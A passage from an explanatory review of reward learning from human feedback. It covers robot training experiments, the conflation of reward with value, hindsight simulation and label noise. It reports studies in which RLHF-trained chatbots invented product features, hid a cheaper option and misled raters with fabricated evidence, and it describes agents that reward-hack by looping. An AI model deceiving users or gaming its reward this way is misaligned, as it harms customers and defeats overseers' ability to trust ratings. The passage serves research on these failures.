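A second experiment addressed this objection with 42 people recruited online. Each trained a simulated robot in a 30-square maze, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The experimenters assigned each robot a discount factor at random from 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, so each trainer saw how an agent with that discount factor responded to their feedback. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

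Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten trainers.

The trainers adapted their feedback to the robot's discount factor. All those with a γ = 0 robot gave mostly positive feedback, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer of a γ = 0.9 robot reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that reached it. The feedback models of 35 of the 42 trainers still contained at least one loop with positive total feedback, including those of half the trainers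 who had mostly punished.

The experimenters did not control how much praise each trainer gave, so these ratios alone cannot show that praise caused the failures. In 2014, Knox and Stone ran a better test in which reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could keep earning praise, instead of ending the episode. If direct trips to the goal earn +1 a step, repeating them forever at γ = 0.99 is worth 100, twice as much as the loop in the earlier example.

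With this change and 107 new trainers, success no longer depended much on the discount factor, as long as it was below 1. The group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Removing the penalty for finishing solved most of the problem, as expected from the loop explanation.

### A route or a goal

Knox and Stone also tested what the successful robots had learned. They placed each one on ten squares away from the best route, and 18 of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the best route two squares before the goal, so that a robot had to find another way round:

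| Discount factor | Successful robots that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

All these robots had done well in training, but most of those that could get round the obstacle were far-sighted. The short-sighted robots had learned a route, by learning which move the trainer would praise on each square. Nearly half of those with γ = 0.99 had learned something closer to a goal. The discount factor therefore seems to affect which objective a robot learns as well as how often it succeeds. Part of the difference could arise because robots with different discount factors visited different squares during training. The robots also had an accurate map of the maze for planning, which many agents lack.

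In larger tasks, an agent can't keep recalculating the value of every state. Knox and Stone imitated this limit with a planner that mostly updated states near the robot. In the continuing version of the maze, these robots took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for robots that updated every square. All value estimates started at zero, so generous feedback made familiar squares look better than distant ones that the planner had never updated. The robots stayed near the familiar squares, so they received no feedback near the goal that could have corrected the estimates. The reward favoured going to the goal, but the robots estimated the values wrongly, so this failure is closer to misplaced credit than the endless loops are.

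Another experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. When episodes ended at the goal or the pit, robots with the weaker planner succeeded more often than those with the better one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less able to find the loops.

### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

Real trainers differ in when they give feedback and how generous it is, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of delay. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used simulated trainers instead in *DQN-TAMER*. In one task, an agent searched an eight-by-eight maze for a goal, and the trainer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer and −1 for any other move. The agent could not accumulate reward by moving in endless loops, because each step back cancelled the reward for a step forward.

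The feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent ignores the delay and credits each signal to its latest move. If it alternates between moving forward and back, the average credit for a forward move is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the feedback discourages the right move. If it moves at random, the feedback meant for other moves averages out, and its own feedback still raises the credit for a forward move by 0.3 points. A delay of one step can therefore weaken the signal or reverse it, depending on the agent's pattern of moves.

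Arakawa and colleagues compared four learners. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) learned only from the maze's own reward. A second learner added the human feedback to that reward without correcting for delay. The third was Deep TAMER, which learned only from the feedback. Their own method, DQN-TAMER, learned a separate value function from each source and chose the action with the highest combined score:

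$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left( \alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a) \right)$$

Q̂ estimates the long-term reward from the maze, and Ĥ predicts the trainer's feedback. The weight α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer guides early exploration and then gradually loses influence.

The learner that simply added the feedback did better than the standard DQN when there was no delay, but lost this advantage when there was. When feedback was often missing, every method that used it did worse, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. Deep TAMER also stopped improving when the trainer left after 30 episodes, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the maze. DQN-TAMER performed best even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

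These results concern learning speed and reward. Arakawa and colleagues did not move the goal or block a route, so the experiment does not show whether late feedback left any agent with a different objective. In DQN-TAMER, any effect of late feedback on the objective should fade as the trainer's weight approaches zero. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot with feedback inferred from a person's facial expressions on camera. The system mistook positive for negative, or the reverse, about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to get through a maze. If such mistakes are random, they reduce the average signal from 1 to 0.7 but do not reverse it.

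### Praise for improvement

The meaning of a key press can also change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or followed the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. The trainers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and their ratings for the first step of that round differed:

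| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Followed the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. A good action's advantage falls to zero as the agent adopts it, which would also explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

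COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback as the credit in the usual policy update, so it needs no critic. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, it applies the feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, which was six in the robot experiment. Eligibility traces then give some credit to earlier actions. The trainer in that experiment had keys for −1, +1 and +4. For −1 and +1, the credit halved with about every half second further back in time. For +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so one key press could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the researchers.

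TAMER can go wrong when a trainer's praise declines. To show this, researchers used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until it was below the estimate for driving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action it follows.

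The problem here was how TAMER interpreted the feedback, not when the feedback arrived. TAMER treated praise as a fixed score for an action, when the trainer meant it as encouragement. COACH also depends on interpreting feedback correctly. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the feedback represents a reward, a desired policy or an advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks that learn from images in the game Minecraft.

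### From key presses to comparisons

In RLHF for language models, people usually compare finished answers. Each choice is recorded with the answers it refers to, even if the rater takes a minute to decide, so reaction time should not cause the timing errors that TAMER corrects. Interpreting what the rating means is still a problem.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study two interpretations of how people choose between short clips of behaviour. The standard interpretation is that people prefer the clip with more reward. The other is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the return lost by not acting optimally. Suppose the agent loses a point with every step, and takes two steps towards a goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the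 second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, which only the regret interpretation predicts.

Under either interpretation, the learned function g predicts a choice between clips σ₁ and σ₂ by adding up its scores for the steps in each:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left( \sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t}) \right)$$

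If people judge by regret, g approximates the optimal advantage. If the scores were exact, the best action in every state would score 0 and the others would score less, so no loop could have a positive total. But learned scores are not exact, and when the clips have equal lengths, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine whether a typical step scores above or below zero.

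This constant matters if an agent adds up the scores. In 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the scores with agents that took the action with the highest score. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Agents that added up the scores avoided finishing when that total was positive and tried to finish when it was negative.

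Language models have mostly avoided this problem because their designers treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between replies. If designers instead added up the scores over a conversation, and a typical reply scored +0.5, the model could raise its total by prolonging the conversation. Subtracting 1 from every score would leave the fit to the raters' comparisons unchanged, but would reward the model for ending the conversation early. Setting γ to 0 removes both incentives, but a reply then gets no credit for its effects later in the conversation, so the rater has to foresee them when judging it.

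## Theory and experiments: raters who judge before the outcome is known

A person who asks a chatbot for investment advice can rate the answer within a minute, but may not learn for years whether the advice was good. The rating is therefore partly a forecast. Even an accurate forecast can distort training, because the algorithm may treat reward that the rater expects later as if the agent had already earned it. And if the system can influence the forecast, it can raise its rating by making people too optimistic. Both problems arise because people give feedback before they know the outcome, rather than because feedback arrives late.

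### A state worth passing through

In the maze with keys and chests, holding a key earns no reward, but it has a high value because it lets the agent open a chest later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say that a learned reward conflates the two when it gives a state reward for its value. They study the consequences in an environment with three states:

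| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 a step, the worst possible.

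Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 1 point instead of −1. Moving on earns 21 points of this proxy reward every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying earns 1 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the instrumental state forever and loses a point of true reward at every step. The proxy gives the terminal state twenty times as much as the instrumental state, but the agent can return to the terminal state only after a long wait in the common state.

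This calculation uses the average reward over unlimited time, as Marklund and colleagues do. A more short-sighted agent would behave better. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent would move on, because staying is worth 10 points of proxy reward and moving on is worth at least 19. With γ = 0.99, it would stay, because staying is worth 100 and moving on only about 41.

### How much conflation is enough

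Marklund and colleagues define conflation by the equation

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r̂ is the learned reward, r is the true reward, and V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. The constants c and k allow for differences of scale and starting point, which don't change the best policy. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the learned reward is the value.

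In the example, the instrumental state is worth 18.6 points more than the common state, because an agent that reaches it has already got through a wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.186 on average. The terminal state is worth 19.8 points more than the common state. A degree of conflation of 0.1 gives learned rewards of about 0, 1 and 20, as in the calculation above. Staying becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.06.

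Their first theorem states that any fixed degree of conflation β, however small, is enough to produce the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. How large and how small depends on β, so slight conflation doesn't ruin every version of the example. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.05 would leave the best policy unchanged.

### Correct comparisons and a wrong reward

The second theorem concerns how a learned reward comes to contain value. Someone comparing two short clips from a chess game will probably prefer the one that leaves the player in a better position, even if neither shows a win. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the value of its final state. Researchers usually train reward models on a different assumption, that people prefer the clip with more reward in it.

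Suppose both clips start in state s and last one step, with one ending in state x and the other in state y. The reward in s is the same for both, so it cancels out. The rater prefers the first clip with probability

$$\text{logistic}\big(V_*(x) - V_*(y)\big)$$

while the reward model predicts

$$\text{logistic}\big(\hat{r}(x) - \hat{r}(y)\big)$$

The reward model fits the rater's choices exactly only if the difference in learned reward equals the difference in value. If the comparisons also link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

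In the three-state example, the learned rewards are then 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the instrumental state earns 18.6 a step, and moving on earns about 0.38. Under the third theorem, the agent will stay whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The true task is worth doing only if M is greater than 1, so the agent fails in almost every version of the task that is worth doing.

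More comparisons would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. The rater also makes no mistake. When the agent is in the instrumental state, the rater prefers the clip in which it moves on, and the reward model ranks the clips the same way (19.8 against 18.6). The agent stays only because it adds up the learned reward over many steps. An agent that looked only one step ahead would move on and follow the best policy. Knox and Stone's robots had the same difficulty with loops, but there the trainers' generous praise made the loops attractive, whereas here accurate forecasts are enough to do so.

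The same forecasts would be harmless if the agent received reward for an increase in value instead of for being in a valuable state. Potential-based shaping works this way, as does the advantage that Knox and colleagues studied. In the example, the advantage is 0 for moving on and about −1.2 for staying.

When raters compare longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in this case too, but their theorem about reward learning covers only comparisons of single steps.

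### Where conflation would do harm

Marklund and colleagues draw from the example two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, the agent can often visit other states that have a high value but a reward well below average.

The main hypothetical case is a chatbot that treats obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer periods as treatment progresses. A reward model trained on choices between therapists' transcripts would probably reward the short exercises, because they usually lead to improvement. A cured patient leaves, so the chatbot can earn the reward for a cure only once. It could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

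This would require training that adds up reward over many sessions, which developers of language models have mostly avoided. A therapist's transcript also shows how long each exercise lasted, so a reward model might learn that repetition without progress is bad. Marklund and colleagues expect the provider to notice and correct such an obvious failure, but warn that the chatbot might then start pursuing another intermediate goal.

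The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general theorem to future work. The paper also says that its definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Do learned rewards contain value?

Marklund and colleagues cite an observation from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari agents on comparisons between clips of one to two seconds. After 1,400 comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from, because it was positive for "all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward".

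This supports the claim that learned rewards can contain value, but not that the value comes from human forecasts. The 1,400 comparisons came from a program that made no forecasts and always chose the clip with more true reward. Another possible cause is credit assignment within the clip. The reward model receives one label for the whole clip and must infer which moments earned the reward. With limited data, it may also assign reward to whatever usually happens just before those moments.

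The same paper offers better evidence about human raters. In Enduro, a driving game in which the player must overtake other cars, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The resulting agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score, though this was a single training run. Rewarding the means helped here, perhaps because a driver can overtake repeatedly, so the first condition for harm does not hold.

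*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides a closer match to the three-state example. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from this study in which the learned reward is high when the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent stays at the top instead of continuing. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely.

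The behaviour fits the theory, but its cause is uncertain. Ibarz and colleagues used simulated raters that judged clips by the game's score in most of their experiments, and they instructed their human raters to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In some runs, the program automatically ranked clips of expert play above the agent's early attempts. This ranking could give reward to any place an expert passes through, including a ladder, without anyone forecasting what comes next.

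### Separating goals from expectations

If raters judge clips partly by what they expect to happen next, a reward model could account for that. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, fit two functions to the comparisons, one for the reward in the clip and one for the value the rater assigns to its final state. The agent then trains only on the reward function.

In one illustration, a robot on a grid must reach a treasure and loses a point for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps that end closer to the treasure. Most people would prefer the longer clip, even though it loses more points. Someone who wrongly believed that the left edge of the grid connected to the right edge might prefer the shorter one. A model that interprets choices as reflecting advantages, and assumes that the person's beliefs are correct, would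 wrongly infer a large reward on the left. If reward and value are separate functions, the mistaken belief affects only the estimated value of the final state.

The data can separate the two functions because clips that end in the same state have the same value term, so a preference between them can depend only on the reward collected along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, if a pair of functions fits all of a person's preferences between clips, its reward function correctly expresses the person's goals, even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. One assumption is that people evaluate every clip with the same expectations about the future. This would fail if a clip changed those expectations, as a chatbot's answer can.

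### Forecasts that the system can influence

A salesperson can satisfy a customer by describing a product accurately or by exaggerating. If the customer rates the conversation before using the product, both approaches may get the same score. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF gives language models an incentive to exaggerate for this reason. They compare two ways of estimating how much a conversation will benefit the customer:

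$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In both, s is the actual state of the world, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U is the benefit the customer can expect, given s and what they will go on to do. The foresight value averages U using the customer's own beliefs b, which depend on z and therefore on what the chatbot told them. The hindsight value averages U using the beliefs P of a separate simulator that does not take the conversation as evidence about the product.

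Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and is considering one that lacks it. Buying a suitable television at the lowest available price has a utility of 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K resolution and the customer becomes 90% sure of it, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator with the correct specification would give the purchase a value of −1. Even a simulator with no information about the resolution, assuming even odds, would give it a value of 0, whatever the chatbot claimed.

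The chatbot can still influence the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do no systematic harm because they don't depend on the conversation, but if the simulator consistently overrates one brand, the chatbot would get more reward by steering customers towards it. Hindsight simulation removes the incentive to create false beliefs in the rater, but it may leave an incentive to exploit the simulator's errors.

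Liang and colleagues also calculate how much of the future the rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the part that they don't see can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, this limit is 99 when N is 0, about 36 when N is 100, and about 0.65 when N is 500. Looking ahead briefly therefore guarantees little if important consequences could come much later. It may be enough for buying a television, because the customer learns most of what matters as soon as they switch it on.

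### Training a shop assistant

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model plays a customer who talks to two chatbots, decides what to buy from each, sees a simulated outcome, and then says which service was better. In ordinary RLHF, the customer makes this judgement straight after the conversations. The simulated outcome can give partial hindsight, where a buyer learns, for example, whether the product meets their requirement, or oracle hindsight, where they receive the full information.

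The chatbots used two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as customer, rater and simulator. Each shop had three options with eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer could not. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They trained with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model. For Llama-2-7B, the final results were as follows, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

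| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell so far that customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example with three televisions, this chatbot told a customer that two had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly said that none had it. Results for restaurant recommendations and online courses followed the same pattern. Using the smaller, less accurate model as the simulator still produced positive utility, so the benefit did not depend on a simulator much stronger than the chatbot.

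Ordinary RLHF assigned credit correctly, because the false claims did earn higher ratings. The failure was reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the immediate rating used as the reward was only a proxy for the customer's eventual benefit.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the effect carried over to tasks outside the shop. On HaluEval, which asks a model to recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after RLHS. On another test of hallucination, the averages were 44%, 43% and 50%, in the same order. RLHF therefore lowered scores outside its training task, by seven points on the first test and one on the second. We cannot tell from these scores whether the model had learned to please customers, to make positive claims or to pay less attention to the facts. A more direct test would be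 to tell the chatbot that the customer will check the specification before giving a rating. A chatbot that pursues ratings should then stop inventing features, while one that has learned a habit of making positive claims would continue.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use the trained chatbots. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was the measure of regret.

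| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although the outcomes were very different. A developer looking only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot. Liang and colleagues found a clear correlation between a person's immediate rating and their true utility for the hindsight chatbot, but no significant correlation for the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47).

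The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret all had p-values of 0.00005 or less. These p-values may overstate the certainty, because the 200 participants shared only ten scenarios. Participants also chose from fixed questions and received answers that the chatbots had written in advance, so they could not press for details if they were suspicious. Someone spending their own money might have checked the specification elsewhere.

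The participants tested the finished chatbots, but their ratings were not used in training. The claim that real RLHF would have the same effect therefore depends on how well the simulated customer represents people. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer's preference every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten in about one study in twenty. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals, whose errors are a separate problem in ratings.

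### What hindsight leaves out

Showing raters one outcome removes the incentive to mislead them about it, but can leave an incentive to mislead them about the alternatives they don't see. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Because the customer overpaid, the utility was only 770/950, or about 0.81. But a rater who learns only whether the purchase has adjustable racks would be satisfied.

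The experiments also do not separate the timing of the feedback from the information it is based on. A rater with the full product list could detect a false claim about 8K resolution immediately, without any simulated purchase. A useful control would give raters this list at the end of the conversation. If their feedback then trained an equally good chatbot, the benefit in this task would have come from access to facts that already existed. No such list exists for investment or medical advice, because the relevant facts depend on what happens later.

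Simulation is also hardest for those tasks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not capture a complex chain of consequences, and that people with different preferences may value the same outcome differently. The study's models were small by current standards, and shopping has an unusually clear measure of success. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 raises a similar question about a widely used system, but the cause was not controlled as it would be in an experiment.

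Developers could instead wait for real outcomes, which would replace premature feedback with delayed reward. If they record which conversation each outcome belongs to, they can still credit the right conversation after a long wait. But other causes also affect the outcome during that time. A patient's health a year after receiving advice also depends on their job, other treatments and luck, so developers would need many more conversations to detect the effect of the advice. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait and much of this noise, but the reward is then only as accurate as the simulator's forecast.

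## Theory and experiments: random and systematic errors in ratings

Raters can misjudge an answer even when they have all the facts they need. Someone who compares hundreds of answers a day will sometimes click on the wrong one, and may also tend to choose longer answers because they look more thorough. Wrong clicks mostly cancel out over many comparisons because they go in both directions, but a preference for longer answers always shifts the ratings in the same direction, so a model trained on them can learn to write longer answers.

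### How errors change the learned reward

Most reward models for language models turn the difference between two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability of preference with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a share p of the labels favours A, the best-fitting difference in scores, called the margin, is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer A, which gives a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. If one label in five then flips at random, the share for A becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The learned margin is only 0.75, a little over half the true one, but A still scores higher. In general, if each label flips with probability ε, the observed share p̃ satisfies

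$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The better answer therefore stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer a short correct answer to a longer wrong one, but 30% of them choose the longer one anyway because it looks more thorough. The short answer gets only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the votes, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher. More comparisons would make this result more certain. If 30% of all labels had flipped at random instead, the short answer would still have won, with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the votes.

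| Error | True share | Observed share | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all labels flip | 80% | 68% | +1.39 | +0.75 |
| 30% of all labels flip | 60% | 54% | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| 30% of votes for the short answer go to the long one | 60% | 42% | +0.41 | −0.32 |

### Experiments with random flips

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular set of human comparisons, are noise. Its theory implies that the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Relative to perfect labels, this factor is about 2.8 when 20% are flipped and 25 when 40% are.

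Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of preferences, using DPO and two related methods, while raising the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points. Accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high in the set where the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were far apart. It began to fall at a lower flip rate in the set where they were closer together.

An experiment in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) continued past 50%. It trained a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, so that statements with the same stance end up close together. Each of the 750 training examples contained a statement, a match with the same stance and a distractor on the same subject. The experimenters swapped the match and the distractor in some of the examples:

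| Examples swapped | Accuracy on hard test cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 17.3% |

The model scored 48.3% before this training. With half the labels wrong, the labels contained no information and training achieved almost nothing, unlike the random rewards in mathematics training. The model learned the opposite preference only when most of the labels were wrong. These results follow the pattern that the formula predicts, although the training was not RLHF.

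A designer who knows the flip rate can undo its average effect. In the first example, (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) gives back the true share of 0.8. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses the same principle for both RLHF and DPO, by inverting a statistical model of the noise. An older method, conservative DPO, mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its opposite. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives the formula, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

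$$\mathcal{L}^{\varepsilon}(x, y_c, y_r) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(x, y_r, y_c)$$

This keeps the model from becoming too confident about any single label, but it does not recover the true preference. With many labels for the same pair, it would turn the observed 68% into a target of about 61%, even further from 80%.

Another option is a symmetric loss, for which the losses for a label and its opposite add up to a constant. Random flips then rescale the average loss without changing which model minimises it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with up to 40% of the labels flipped. The symmetric loss consistently outperformed ordinary DPO, conservative DPO and one other noise-robust variant.

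These corrections assume that the errors are random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on answer length and favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped based on length, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method does not model the noise, and its performance declined more gradually.

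### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers could check independently whether each output was correct.

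They trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 readers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each task. The judges had 3 minutes for an answer or 10 minutes for a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

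RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters approved many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
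| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Models trained on actual correctness improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour. But the time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose judgements were used to train the task-specific reward model, so the study does not show that hurried ratings taught the model to mislead.

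Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, both answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether the model's answer was correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

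Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline seems to have depended on other details too. They tested only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems, but did not retrain that model.

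In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the design, saying that truncating long texts is common in popular training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long article. Even so, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. They are better evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds and cannot depend on the facts.

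### Raters who see only part of what happened

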